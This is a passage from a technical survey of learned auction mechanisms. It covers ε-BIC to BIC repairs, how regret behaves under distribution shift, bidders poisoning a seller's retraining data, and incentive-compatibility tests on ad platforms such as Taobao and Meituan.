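Economists have also developed ways to repair existing mechanisms that are nearly Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that no bidder can gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by lying when her rivals are honest. The methods here assume that each bidder's private information, called her *type*, comes from a finite list.

*Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives a transformation that alternates between two steps. The *rotation* step handles types that would do better with each other's outcomes. Suppose a bidder has two equally likely types, and the mechanism gives her one of two options.

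| Type | Values for options 1 and 2 | Gets | Price | Utility | Utility from claiming the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.6 | option 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.5 | option 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Each type would rather have the other's outcome, so the mechanism swaps the two outcomes. Neither type now wants to lie, the seller still earns 0.4, and the total value of the allocation rises. If the types have different probabilities, the method swaps only a fraction of the more likely type's outcomes, which keeps the overall mix of outcomes unchanged.

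The *payment-reducing* step handles envy in one direction. Suppose a high type values an item at 1 and gets it for 0.75, while a low type values it at 0.5 and gets it half the time for an average payment of 0.2. The high type earns 0.25 by being honest and $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ by claiming to be low. The low type gains nothing by claiming to be high. Lowering the high type's price to 0.70 removes her gain from lying, and average revenue falls from 0.475 to 0.45.

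With more types, one price cut can make the cheaper outcome attractive to another type, whose price must then also fall. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the total revenue loss is at most $\varepsilon$ times the number of types, summed over bidders, and that welfare never falls. They show that this bound is nearly tight using a chain in which each type can gain slightly by reporting the type below it. With 100 equally likely types and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, type $j$ pays $0.001j$, and average revenue is 0.0505. Removing every gain from lying without lowering welfare reduces every payment to 0.001. The repair therefore loses 98% of the revenue, although no type could have gained more than 0.001 by lying.

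Conitzer and colleagues compare revenue before and after the repair, assuming that bidders report honestly in both cases. If bidders were already lying before the repair, the seller may have collected less than the calculated revenue, and her actual loss from the repair would then be smaller.

### Why low average regret is harder to repair

Learned auctions usually come with an estimate of expected regret, which also averages over the bidder's own type. Conitzer and colleagues prove the same revenue guarantee starting from expected regret when types are uniformly distributed. For other distributions, they prove that no conversion can always preserve welfare and keep the revenue loss negligible, even with one bidder.

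A rare type can have a large regret without affecting the average regret. In the following example, a mechanism gives one bidder one of three options.

| Type | Probability | Gets | Value | Price before | Highest price after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.95% | option 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rare | 0.1% | option 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| High | 49.95% | option 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The rare type also values option 1 at 0.5, and the high type also values option 2 at 0.6. All other values are zero. The rare type can gain 0.4 by claiming to be low, but it is so rare that expected regret is only 0.0004. The low type can't pay more than 0.1, so the repair must lower the rare type's price to 0.2. The high type could then gain 0.4 by claiming to be rare, so its price must fall to 0.6. Average revenue drops from 0.55 to 0.35. Making the rare type rarer pushes expected regret towards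 zero, but the revenue loss stays at about 0.2. A conversion that preserves welfare can't avoid this loss by changing the allocation, because every other allocation has less total value.

### What the seller has to know about the distribution

The repair by Conitzer and colleagues needs each type's exact average allocation and payment over all combinations of the rivals' types. With five rivals and 100 types each, computing one average directly means adding up ten billion cases. In *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2020) avoid that calculation by running the original mechanism on sampled reports.

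Their approach builds on *replica-surrogate matching*. The mechanism draws several replicas, which are other types the bidder might have had, and a set of surrogates, which are types she could compete under. It then matches replicas to surrogates to maximize their total utility, and the bidder enters the original mechanism as the surrogate matched to her reported type. In effect, the matching picks the best surrogate for her, so she has no reason to misreport her type.

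The matching depends on the average value of each identity to each type. If the mechanism estimated these averages from samples, even a tiny error could sometimes make it pick the wrong identity, and honesty would no longer be exactly optimal. Cai and colleagues use a *Bernoulli factory*, a procedure that turns flips of a coin with unknown bias into a flip whose bias is an exact function of the unknown one. This lets the mechanism make random choices with exactly the right probabilities without computing the averages.

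| Conversion | Access needed | Bound on revenue loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conitzer and colleagues | exact averages for every type | $\varepsilon$ times the total number of types |
| Cai and colleagues, if bidders can get nothing | samples of types, runs of the mechanism | order $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ |
| Cai and colleagues, any set of outcomes | full type distributions, runs of the mechanism | order $n\varepsilon$ times the types per bidder |

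These guarantees are weak for the learned auctions in earlier sections. With two bidders, two items and ten levels per value, each bidder has 100 types. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first bound allows a loss of 0.2 from revenue of about 0.88. With 50 levels, it allows a loss of 5, which is more than all the items are worth. The bound of order $n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ doesn't grow with the number of types, but it is 0.063 times an unspecified constant, and it applies only to a finite set of types. The actual loss could be much smaller than either bound.

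With several bidders, the conversion also guarantees only Bayesian incentive compatibility, which is weaker than strategy-proofness. The half-price auction from the first section is already Bayesian incentive compatible, so the conversion need not change it, even though a bidder who learns her rival's report can profit from lying. The conversion guarantees a strategy-proof mechanism only when there is one bidder. *GemNet* listed the conversion from low expected regret to exact strategy-proofness for several bidders as an open problem.

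### What the proofs take for granted

RochetNet and affine maximizers only require the computer to pick the true maximum during the auction and, for affine maximizers, to charge the right price. GemNet also requires Lipschitz constants that are correct over the whole region of possible values. To keep these constants small, it divides each layer's weights by their largest singular value. This limits how much the output can change relative to the Euclidean distance between inputs, but the proof measures distance by the largest change in any single value. Converting between the two distances can multiply the constant by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 2 when the rivals have four values between them.

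Integer-programming solvers also accept small violations of their constraints, often around one part in a million. In GemNet, a large constant $M$ can magnify these violations, because the program switches constraints off by adding $M$ times a binary variable. If the solver accepts 0.99999 as 1 and $M$ is 10, a constraint can be off by 0.0001. That is small next to a margin of 0.01, but the proof uses the whole margin, so the designer should enlarge the margin to cover the error. The revenue bound of Jiang and colleagues depends on payments cancelling exactly, which their network achieves only up to rounding error. Repeating the last calculation in exact arithmetic would remove that error.

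All of these guarantees assume that the mechanism's formula describes what bidders want. Suppose the seller uses the optimal one-bidder menu from earlier, which offers either item for 2/3 and both for about 0.86. A bidder values each item at 0.8 but has no use for a second one. If she reports 0.8 for each, the mechanism adds the reports, values the pair at 1.6, and sells her both items for 0.86, though they are worth only 0.8 to her. If she reports 0.8 and 0, she gets one item for 2/3 and gains 0.13. The menu is still independent of her report, but the mechanism picks the wrong entry because she can't express her preferences in the form of report it accepts. A bidder with a tight budget or a dislike of lotteries can face the same problem, so the designer has to choose a form of report that fits the bidders before any of these proofs apply.

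## Regret when bidders differ from the training data

A proof of strategy-proofness covers every valuation profile, so if the seller misjudges the bidders, the proof still holds and she loses only revenue. Suppose she expects one bidder with a value uniform between 0 and 1 and posts a price of 0.5, which would earn 0.25 on average. If the value is actually uniform between 0 and 0.8, that price earns 0.1875 on average, while a price of 0.4 would have earned 0.2. The bidder has no reason to lie under either distribution.

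A baseline from Guo and colleagues shows the same thing on a larger scale. They computed Myerson's auction as if bidders' values were independent, then ran it on bidders whose values were correlated. On seven two-bidder distributions in which each bidder's value has a uniform marginal distribution, this baseline earned 1% to 7% less than the auction they trained on the correct distribution, about 4% on average. It was exactly strategy-proof on all seven.

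Low expected regret does not protect against a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a mechanism and the cases it handles in use. Regret at a given profile is fixed once the network is trained, but expected regret weights each profile by how often it occurs, and a shift changes those weights. Bayesian incentive compatibility has the same problem, since the half-price auction from the first section rewards honesty only when values are uniform. A proven bound on maximum regret holds under any shift within the range of values that the proof covers.

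A shift can come from a new population of bidders, a different number of bidders or items, or bidders who change their reports for strategic reasons.

### How much expected regret can rise

Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the new one. Their *total variation distance* $d(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of profiles. If the distance is 0.1, we can pair each draw from $Q$ with a draw from $P$ so that the two are identical 90% of the time. Identical profiles have identical regret. In the other 10% of pairs, regret can rise by at most the maximum regret $M$, because it is never negative. Therefore

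$$\mathbf E_Q[\mathrm{rgt}] \;\le\; \mathbf E_P[\mathrm{rgt}] + M \cdot d(P,Q).$$

Lotan and colleagues tested a RegretNet auction with two bidders and three items and found an average regret of 0.011 and a largest observed regret of 0.164. With a distance of 0.1, the formula gives $0.011 + 0.0164$, or about 0.027, so a modest shift could multiply expected regret by about two and a half.

Even this figure is optimistic, because $M$ must be the true maximum regret, and 0.164 is only the largest value observed on 10,000 test profiles. Those profiles came from the old distribution, so they could easily miss a region where the new bidders' valuations often fall. The search for misreports may also have understated regret at the tested profiles, as You and colleagues found for other networks. The only upper limit on $M$ that needs no search is the value of all three items, which is 3. Setting $M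 = 3$ gives a bound of 0.311, more than a fifth of the auction's revenue.

Small changes also add up across a profile. If each value's distribution moves by 0.02 and the values are independent, the distance between the distributions of whole profiles can reach 0.11 with two bidders and three items, and 0.45 with three bidders and ten items.

A different bound does not depend on maximum regret. If no profile is more than $c$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then expected regret rises by at most a factor of $c$. Suppose that regret in the earlier example peaks in the corner of the space of profiles where all values are high. With two bidders and two items, a peak of 0.35 gave an average of about 0.001. If the new bidders' values are all uniform between 0.5 and 1, profiles in that region become 16 times as likely. Average regret rises to 0.017, which is exactly 16 times the old figure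 and therefore equal to this bound. The bound based on total variation distance is 0.33.

With three bidders and ten items, a peak regret of 0.9 gave an average of about 0.0012 under the training distribution. For the same richer bidders, the average is about 0.42. The ratio $c$ is now $2^{30}$, so the second bound is also uninformative. This pattern of regret is invented, but it shows that an average that looks harmless in a large auction can depend almost entirely on who takes part.

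### Values outside the training range

If new bidders have values that never occurred in training, $c$ is infinite and the training average contains no information about their regret. Suppose RegretNet is trained on values between 0 and 1, and a new bidder values an item at 1.5. Its formulas still prevent it from selling an item twice or charging an honest bidder more than her allocation is worth to her. But training never penalized profitable lies for bidders with such values, so any low regret there would come from how the network extrapolates.

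The same gap can exist inside the range. If every bidder in the training data valued the two items equally, the data cover only a small part of the possible profiles and include no bidder who wants just one item.

Cutting off all reports at 1 can still give a bidder with value 1.5 a reason to misreport, because the outcome for a report of 1 may not be the best one available to her. The mechanism in *Multi-Item Mechanisms without Item-Independence* (Brustle, Cai and Daskalakis, 2019) instead replaces any report outside the expected range with the report inside the range that is best for that bidder. She then has no reason to misreport, at least if her rivals behave as the seller's model predicts.

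### Auctions of a different size

Few published experiments measure regret as well as revenue on data unlike the training data. In the most detailed ones, Ivanov and colleagues varied the size of the auction. Their network, RegretFormer, accepts any number of bidders and items, so they could train it at one size and test it at others. They drew bidders' values from a uniform distribution throughout.

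| Trained on (bidders, items) | Tested on | Revenue | Regret | Revenue if trained for that size | Regret if trained for that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 2, 3 | 1.415 | 0.0010 | 1.416 | 0.0009 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 5 | 2.432 | 0.0094 | 2.453 | 0.0010 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 5 | 2.402 | 0.0325 | 2.453 | 0.0010 |
| 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.775 | 0.2005 | 0.571 | 0.0008 |
| 2, 3 | 3, 10 | 4.929 | 0.2718 | 6.121 | 0.0018 |
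| 3, 10 | 2, 2 | 1.053 | 0.0589 | 0.908 | 0.0005 |

Regret rises most when the number of bidders changes. When the network trained for two bidders faces only one, an honest bidder pays 0.775 on average for items worth at most 1 to her on average. Her average utility is therefore at most 0.225, and lying would raise it by 0.2. EquivariantNet did even worse in one test, with a regret of 0.537 for one bidder and two items after training on three bidders and ten items. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the high regret to complex interactions between participants and note that EquivariantNet's developers had seen similar results.

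Revenue does not reveal this failure and can even rise as regret increases. A seller who looked only at the revenue of 0.775 with one bidder and two items would conclude that her auction had improved, although no strategy-proof auction can earn more than 0.549 in that setting. In the last row, revenue also rises, from 0.908 to 1.053, while regret increases about a hundredfold.

The low regrets in the table are much less trustworthy than the high ones, because a search can only understate regret. You et al. found that the usual search badly understates it for RegretFormer. The search may therefore have missed violations that were already present in training, even though the move from five items to three appears safe.

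Training on several auction sizes at once helps. Ivanov and colleagues trained RegretNet and RegretFormer on five combinations of two or three bidders with three to seven items, then tested them on five other combinations. The two had nearly equal average revenue (2.733 for RegretNet and 2.734 for RegretFormer), but regret was 0.066 for RegretNet and 0.005 for RegretFormer.

RegretNet needs an input of fixed length, so Ivanov and colleagues filled unused places with zeros. A missing bidder therefore has the same input as one who values every item at zero. RegretNet's highest regret, 0.144, came with three bidders and seven items, the only test size that filled every place in the input. No training auction had filled them all. With an earlier training mix that included this size, RegretNet's regret there was 0.004. RegretFormer's regret at this size rose only from 0.006 with the earlier mix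 to 0.009 with the later one.

These tests hold the distribution of each value fixed, so they don't show what happens when bidders become richer or start to prefer different items. Guo and colleagues trained a new auction on each of their 12 adversarial distributions and made it exactly strategy-proof, so their results measure how much revenue the method earns on difficult distributions rather than how an auction performs when its bidders change. An and Du still listed robustness to shifting bidder populations as an open problem in February 2026.

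### Rivals who lie

Bidders may misreport their values, so their reports can differ from the training data even if their values match it exactly. Curry and colleagues argue that low expected regret is still enough, because a rival's lie could also have been an honest report. But expected regret weights such reports only by how often honest bidders make them.

Expected regret can be much higher when bidders differ from the training data. Suppose a bidder can gain 0.5 by lying when her rival's report falls in a window 0.001 wide, and nothing otherwise. If the rival's reports are honest and uniform on [0, 1], as in the training data, the bidder's expected regret is 0.0005. If the rival has learned that reporting inside the window gets him a discount, he will do so every time, and the bidder's expected regret rises to 0.5.

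Less extreme behaviour can also raise regret. Suppose a rival whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 halves all her reports. Each report between 0 and 0.5 becomes twice as likely, so with one item the other bidder's expected regret can at most double. With ten items, it can grow by a factor of up to 1,024 (2^10). It would come close to that limit only if regret were concentrated where all the rival's reports are below 0.5, but the average regret under honest reports can't rule this out.

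Rivals have little reason to lie when maximum regret is low. If every bidder ignores gains below 0.02, say, and maximum regret is below 0.02, then all reports are honest. Low average regret is not enough, because some bidders will have larger gains available, and their lies can give others a reason to lie too. Small gains also don't imply small lies, as the one-bidder certificates of Curry and colleagues showed.

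### Designing for an uncertain distribution

Theorists have mostly studied the related question of how well a mechanism performs when the seller knows the distribution only approximately. For a single item, Brustle and colleagues prove that Myerson's auction stays strategy-proof and earns close to the optimal revenue when it is computed from a distribution slightly different from the true one. The revenue loss is on the order of $nH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the highest possible value and $\varepsilon$ is the *Kolmogorov distance*, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions.

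In 2017, Yang Cai and Constantinos Daskalakis proved a similar result for selling several items with a simple kind of mechanism, and *Computing Simple Mechanisms* (2021) restates it. Bidders arrive one at a time, and each can pay an entry fee and then buy any remaining items at posted prices. A bidder's own report affects neither her fee nor her prices, so a wrong distribution again affects only revenue. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, if each item is worth at most 1 and each value's distribution moves by $\varepsilon$ in Kolmogorov distance, revenue changes by at most $4nm^2\varepsilon$. For two bidders, three items and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound is 0.072. By a standard inequality, estimating one distribution to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million observed values.

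*Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (2021) considers single-item sellers whose samples come from a distribution that is a given Kolmogorov distance from the true one, for example because some of the records are wrong. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't remove that difference.

The most general results for several items settle for approximate Bayesian incentive compatibility. Brustle and colleagues start with a mechanism in which no bidder gains more than $\eta$ on average by lying under the seller's model. They adjust it without using the true distribution, as described above for reports outside the expected range. If the distributions of the bidders' values differ from the model by a total variation distance of $\rho$, summed over bidders, then an additive bidder gains at most

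$$\eta + 2mH\rho$$

by lying. The reason is that a change in the rivals' distributions alters her expected utility from any report by at most $mH\rho$. Utility from honesty can fall by that much while utility from a lie rises by the same amount. For three items worth up to 1 each and $\rho = 0.1$, the extra term is 0.6, so the guarantee has practical value only when the model is very accurate. With one bidder, there are no rivals to misjudge, and Brustle and colleagues obtain exact incentive compatibility.

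Total variation distance can also exaggerate a shift. If a bidder's value is always 0.800 under one distribution and always 0.799 under another, their distance is 1, the largest possible. Brustle and colleagues therefore also use the *Prokhorov distance*, which is at most $\varepsilon$ if we can pair draws from the two distributions so that they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

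The method rounds all reports down to a grid, which makes most pairs of nearby values identical, and then runs a mechanism designed for rounded values. A fixed grid could have a line between 0.799 and 0.800, which would keep them apart, so the mechanism places its grid at random. With grid spacing $\delta$, the expected total variation distance after rounding is at most $(1 + 1/\delta)\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 0.01. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error but separate more pairs.

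Another approach chooses a set of plausible distributions and picks the mechanism with the best worst-case result over that set. Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), cited by An and Du, warn that such a mechanism can perform far worse when the true distribution lies just outside the set. They propose requiring the guarantee to hold in a neighbourhood around the set as well.

### A filter calibrated on old auctions

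Lotan and colleagues propose an acceptance rule that cancels auctions with high predicted regret. The rule assumes that new auctions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. They note that this assumption could fail if bids or values change or if the calibration data is inaccurate, and they leave the effect on regret for future work.

Under the original distribution, the probability that the rule accepts an auction whose regret is too high is at most $\alpha$. If the new auction comes from a distribution at total variation distance $d$ from the original, the probability of any event changes by at most $d$, so the limit becomes $\alpha + d$. For example, a shift of 0.1 raises a limit of 1% to 11%.

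Lotan and colleagues suggest building on *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber and colleagues, 2023), whose method lets the user give more weight to calibration examples that she expects to resemble the new case, such as recent ones. In a slowly changing market, a seller could give last week's auctions more weight than last year's. She would still need to measure regret in those recent auctions, which requires knowing the bidders' true values, not just their bids.

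### Bidding to change the next auction

Retraining a mechanism on recent bids to keep up with a shifting population gives bidders a new reason to lie. Exact strategy-proofness doesn't remove this incentive, because it covers only one auction at a time.

Suppose a seller faces the same bidder repeatedly and sets a posted price based on her past reports. The bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 in each round. If she reports honestly, the seller sets a price of 0.5, and she earns 0.125 per round on average. If she always reports half her value, her reports are uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the seller sets a price of 0.25. To keep her reports consistent, she still buys only when her value is above 0.5, but she pays half as much. Her average utility doubles to 0.25, and the seller's average revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

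In this example the bidder has worked out how the seller sets the price. But An and Du describe research by Nedelec and colleagues (2019) in which bidders learned to exploit a seller's updates without fully knowing the update rule. An and Du list defences against this kind of strategic data poisoning as another open problem.

A seller can exclude a bidder's past reports from the data used to set her prices, just as a menu does not depend on her current report. The bidder could still influence her rivals' prices, and therefore the competition she faces later.

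*Differential privacy* instead limits the influence of every report on the trained mechanism. A randomized training procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing one report multiplies the probability of any set of results by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Suppose a bidder's utility from the resulting mechanism lies between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be her expected utility if she contributes an honest report and $U'$ if she contributes a false one. Then $U' \le e^\varepsilon U$, which gives

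$$U \;\ge\; e^{-\varepsilon}U' \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)U' \;\ge\; U' - \varepsilon.$$

A bidder with one report in the training data can gain at most $\varepsilon$ through her effect on training. The guarantee weakens for bidders who contribute many reports. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per report, a bidder with 100 reports in the data could gain up to 0.1.

*Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy* (Reusche and Della Penna, 2021) studies an extreme case in which the seller knows nothing about the distribution of bidders' values. She trains a RegretNet on the bids of a single auction and then applies it to those same bids. To limit each bidder's influence, the training procedure caps the size of the regret gradient and adds random noise to it. Reusche and Della Penna tested this with five bidders and three items, each worth either 0 or 1 to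 a bidder, and trained a separate auction for every report that one bidder could make.

| | No noise | Noise level 0.03 | Noise level 0.05 | Noise level 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret of the tested bidder | 0.337 | 0.346 | 0.151 | 0.198 |
| Lowest revenue | 1.993 | 1.857 | 1.713 | 1.191 |

Noise at the 0.05 level more than halved regret, to 0.151, which is still large. More noise raised regret again while revenue kept falling. Reusche and Della Penna call the results preliminary. Another of their tables gives regret of at most 0.033 at the same noise level, and they don't explain the difference. Part of the measured regret may also be due to chance. Each report leads to a separately trained auction with its own noise, so measuring regret against the best of them counts gains from lucky draws that the bidder couldn't have predicted.

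The privacy theorem doesn't fully cover this design. In the printed algorithm, only the regret gradient receives noise, while the revenue gradient uses the exact bids. The trained auction then takes the same bids as input, and a bidder can profit from lying then even if her report had no effect on training. Making the auction itself differentially private isn't a simple fix, because an auction whose outcome barely depends on any one bid can't reliably sell to the bidder who values the item most. A seller who retrains on private data would therefore still need an auction that is strategy-proof once training has ended.

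## Measuring incentives in live markets

An advertiser who buys space on websites may enter thousands of auctions a day without seeing the code that picks the winners and sets the prices. Sometimes no single company sees all of it, because an exchange runs one auction and the website's owner runs another among the exchange's winners. Without the network's weights, she can't use a gradient search, and without samples of her rivals' values, she can't estimate offline how much she would gain by lying. She can still vary her own bids and compare the results.

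### An experiment with three bids

Suppose an advertiser values each impression (one showing of her ad) at 1.00 and picks one of three bids at random in each auction.

| Bid | Auctions won | Average payment per auction | Utility if her value is 1.00 | Utility if her value is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

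She earns 0.15 per auction by bidding honestly and 0.20 by bidding 0.80, so she can gain about 0.05 by *shading*, or bidding below her value. If the price were the same every time a given bid won, this gain would have a standard error of 0.023 with 100 auctions per bid and 0.007 with 1,000. The last column can be calculated from the same auctions, because the win rates and payments don't depend on what an impression is worth to her. If her value were 0.80, the honest bid would be the best of the three.

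This gain can be smaller than her expected regret because she has to commit to one bid. The gain averages over her rivals' bids, including their misreports.

### Choosing which bids to test

With many possible bids, testing each one equally often wastes most of the auctions on bad bids. Feng, Schrijvers and Sodomka (2019), in *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions*, treat the choice as an online learning problem. At each time step, the bidder enters $n$ auctions and splits them at random into $m+1$ groups. She bids honestly in one group and uses a different alternative bid in each of the others. Their algorithm, Regret-UCB, chooses the $m$ alternatives with the highest values of

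$$\hat g(b)\,v - \hat p(b) + 2U\sqrt{\frac{2(m+1)\ln t}{n\,N(b)}},$$

where $\hat g(b)$ and $\hat p(b)$ are the win rate and average payment so far, $N(b)$ counts the steps that used bid $b$, and $U$ is a limit on the size of her utility. The last term is a bonus for bids with little data, so a bid gets another test if it has done well or if its results are still uncertain.

An advertiser usually wants the gain at her own known value. A *demand-side platform*, a company that bids for many advertisers, may want the gain at whichever value makes lying most profitable. With $|B|$ possible bids, the platform has to compare $|B|^2$ pairs of a value and a bid instead of $|B|$ bids. After $T$ steps, the error is at most of order

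$$\frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{\ln T}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|B|}{T}\left(\frac{|B|\ln T}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{|B|\ln T}{n}}\right)$$

for the known value and the worst value, respectively.

The constants behind these rates are large. Feng and colleagues simulated generalized second-price auctions with 1,000 possible bids between 0.01 and 10. If each step has 1,024 auctions, there are seven alternative bids, the utility limit is 10, and every inferior bid is worse than the best one by 1, their theorem guarantees an error below 1 only after about 320,000 steps. The algorithm did better in the simulations than choosing bids at random, but Feng and colleagues did not run it in a live market.

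The guarantee also limits only how far the measured gain can fall below the true gain. The measured gain tends to be too high because it is based on the highest of several noisy averages, so even a strategy-proof auction will usually appear to offer a small gain. An advertiser can check for this by testing the bid with the highest average again on new auctions.

### When the seller learns from the test

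Feng and colleagues assume that all auctions are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption fails if the seller uses past bids to set future *reserve prices*, the minimum prices at which it will sell. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Lahaie and colleagues, 2018) develops tests for a buyer who suspects this and shows that several obvious experiments don't work.

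In one test, a buyer adds a fixed amount to every bid and checks whether her reserve price rises. Suppose a buyer with no rivals bids 1.00 or 2.10 equally often. A reserve of 2.10 earns the seller 1.05 on average and a reserve of 1.00 earns 1.00, so the seller picks 2.10. If the buyer adds 0.20 to every bid, the best reserve drops to 1.20, which earns 1.20 against 1.15 for a reserve of 2.30. The buyer bid more and got a lower reserve, so she could wrongly conclude that the seller doesn't use her bids against her. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids this problem in this example, because the best reserve rises by that factor too.

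Randomizing over single impressions can also fail. If the seller computes one reserve price per website, and the buyer raises half her bids at random on each site, both halves face the same reserve and the comparison shows no difference. To detect the effect of her bids on the reserve, she would have to raise all her bids on some sites and none on others, which requires knowing or guessing how the seller groups its data. Lahaie and colleagues validated their tests on real display-auction data in which the buyer sees only what she pays. *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, a workshop version by Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues, adds that a seller's other business rules for reserve prices can hide the effect.

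*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) divides the problem into two conditions that a buyer can test on the same traffic. Each auction, taken alone, must reward honest bidding, and an honest buyer's expected utility today must not depend on her past bids. If both conditions hold, honest bidding is optimal no matter how much the buyer cares about the future. On data from a major ad exchange, the tests could detect first- and second-price auctions whose reserve prices responded to earlier bids, even when the response was delayed.

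Platforms have an easier task, since they can rerun an auction with only one bid changed. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) computes a score from such simulations and applies it to data from an ad exchange and a search engine. The score measures a bidder's incentive to shade all its bids by the same factor, a common strategy in advertising, so it may miss a false bid that is profitable only in particular auctions.

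*On Designing a Two-stage Auction for Online Advertising* (2021) used reruns to check a learned filter that decides which ads enter the auction. For up to a million auction-ad pairs in each dataset, the test multiplied the ad's bid by 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The filter failed if a higher bid ever excluded an ad that a lower bid had let in. Failures were rare enough that the paper counted them per 100,000 tests, but the test could not detect failures that occurred only between two adjacent multiples.

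### Learned auctions on advertising platforms

Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, has used a learned auction since at least 2021. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu et al., 2021) describes a network that scores every ad, ranks the ads by score, and charges each winner the lowest bid that would have kept her position. By design, an ad's score always rises with its bid. For advertisers who want the best position they can get without paying more than a set maximum, this scoring property and the pricing rule make it optimal to bid that maximum, provided that an advertiser's bid does not affect her rivals' scores.

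The same rules don't make honest bidding optimal for an advertiser who maximizes value minus payment, as bidders do in the rest of the learned-auction literature. Suppose a click is worth 1 to her, the top two positions get clicks from 10% and 8% of viewers, and her rivals bid 0.9 and 0.2 with equal scores for equal bids. If she bids 1, she gets the top position at 0.9 per click and earns 0.01 per viewer, but if she bids 0.5, she gets the second position at 0.2 and earns 0.064. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that many Taobao advertisers want as many clicks or sales as possible within a cost limit, in which case the top position is the better outcome. In live tests on Taobao, the auction outperformed the platform's usual alternatives on a mix of business measures.

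At the Chinese delivery platform Meituan, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NGA*, trained a network that arranges ads and ordinary content on a page. As in RegretNet, advertisers pay a fraction of their bids, so the limit on payments is built in but honesty is only a training target. On one day of logged data, they measured regret as a percentage of advertisers' utility:

| Auction | Relative regret | Revenue per 1,000 impressions (rescaled) |
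|---|---|---|
| Second-price rule without learning | 11.4% | 200.42 |
| Taobao's neural auction | 8.5% | 210.39 |
| CGA, an earlier generative auction | 3.8% | 221.49 |
| NGA | 2.9% | 226.47 |

These figures come from a model's predictions of what users would have clicked. Logs also contain bids but not values, so an offline test has to treat the bids as honest even if advertisers had already shaded them. In a live test on 2% of traffic, NGA earned 1.9% more per impression than a version of CGA already in use. Zheng and colleagues report no live measurement of regret, and higher revenue doesn't show that regret is low.

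In *MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026), a transformer proposes candidate feeds, each a sequence of ads and posts, without seeing any bids. The mechanism picks the feed with the highest total value at the reported bids and charges each advertiser the value that everyone else loses because of her presence. This is a special case of the affine maximizers described earlier, so no advertiser can gain by lying about her bid. On a live platform, the proof would also require accurate click predictions, because an advertiser who knew that the platform overestimated her ad's clicks in one feed might misreport her bid to steer the platform towards another.

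Elahi and colleagues tested MIRT only on synthetic data. In the main setting, with 256 candidate feeds, it produced about 4.5% more total value than their adapted versions of CGA and NGA. In the largest setting, MIRT was ahead of both with 256 candidate feeds but fell behind them with 32.

The payments show how much a mechanism's revenue can depend on assuming that advertisers bid honestly. With a strong regret penalty, CGA collected 3.13 and NGA 2.41, compared with MIRT's 2.80. With a weak penalty, CGA collected 4.93 and NGA 4.32, but advertisers could gain 10% to 16% of their utility by lying. That estimate comes from trying 20 bids per advertiser, so the true gain may be larger. It is compatible with the 2.9% from Meituan because the data and networks differ.

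Another recent auction divides banner ads among several winners. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) reports relative regret below 4% at nine true values and says this confirms near incentive compatibility. The test averaged five runs per bid and kept the rival's bid at 0.3, which is too little evidence to support that conclusion for other rival bids.

### Do small gains matter to participants?

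A gain of 2.9% is worth 29,000 a year to an advertiser whose annual utility is a million, which is more than enough to justify some experiments with bidding software. She would probably gain less, because measured regret allows a different lie in every auction. Someone who takes part once, for a small prize, has little reason to look for a profitable lie.

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-Proofness in the Large*, argue that a mechanism is good enough if honesty becomes nearly optimal as the market grows. An auction of many identical units at one market-clearing price meets this standard, because a single bid among thousands rarely moves the price. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails it at any size. A learned auction could also fail in a large market, since the network may let each bidder's report affect her own price.

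Sellers often accept manipulable rules for other reasons. The US Treasury sold its bills in pay-your-bid auctions from 1929 until 1998, when it began charging all winners a single price. Balcan and colleagues note that several large ad exchanges switched to first-price auctions because buyers considered them more transparent.

Until 2005, Boston's school choice system penalized families who didn't know how to exploit its rules. It filled each school first with pupils who had ranked it first, and only then considered second choices, so a family that missed its first choice would usually find a popular second choice full. A local parents' group advised members to put a less popular school second, or even first. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found that 2,910 of 15,135 pupils, or 19%, still listed two oversubscribed schools as their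 top choices. About 27% of those pupils got no place at any school they had listed. Boston replaced the system with a strategy-proof procedure, partly to remove this penalty.

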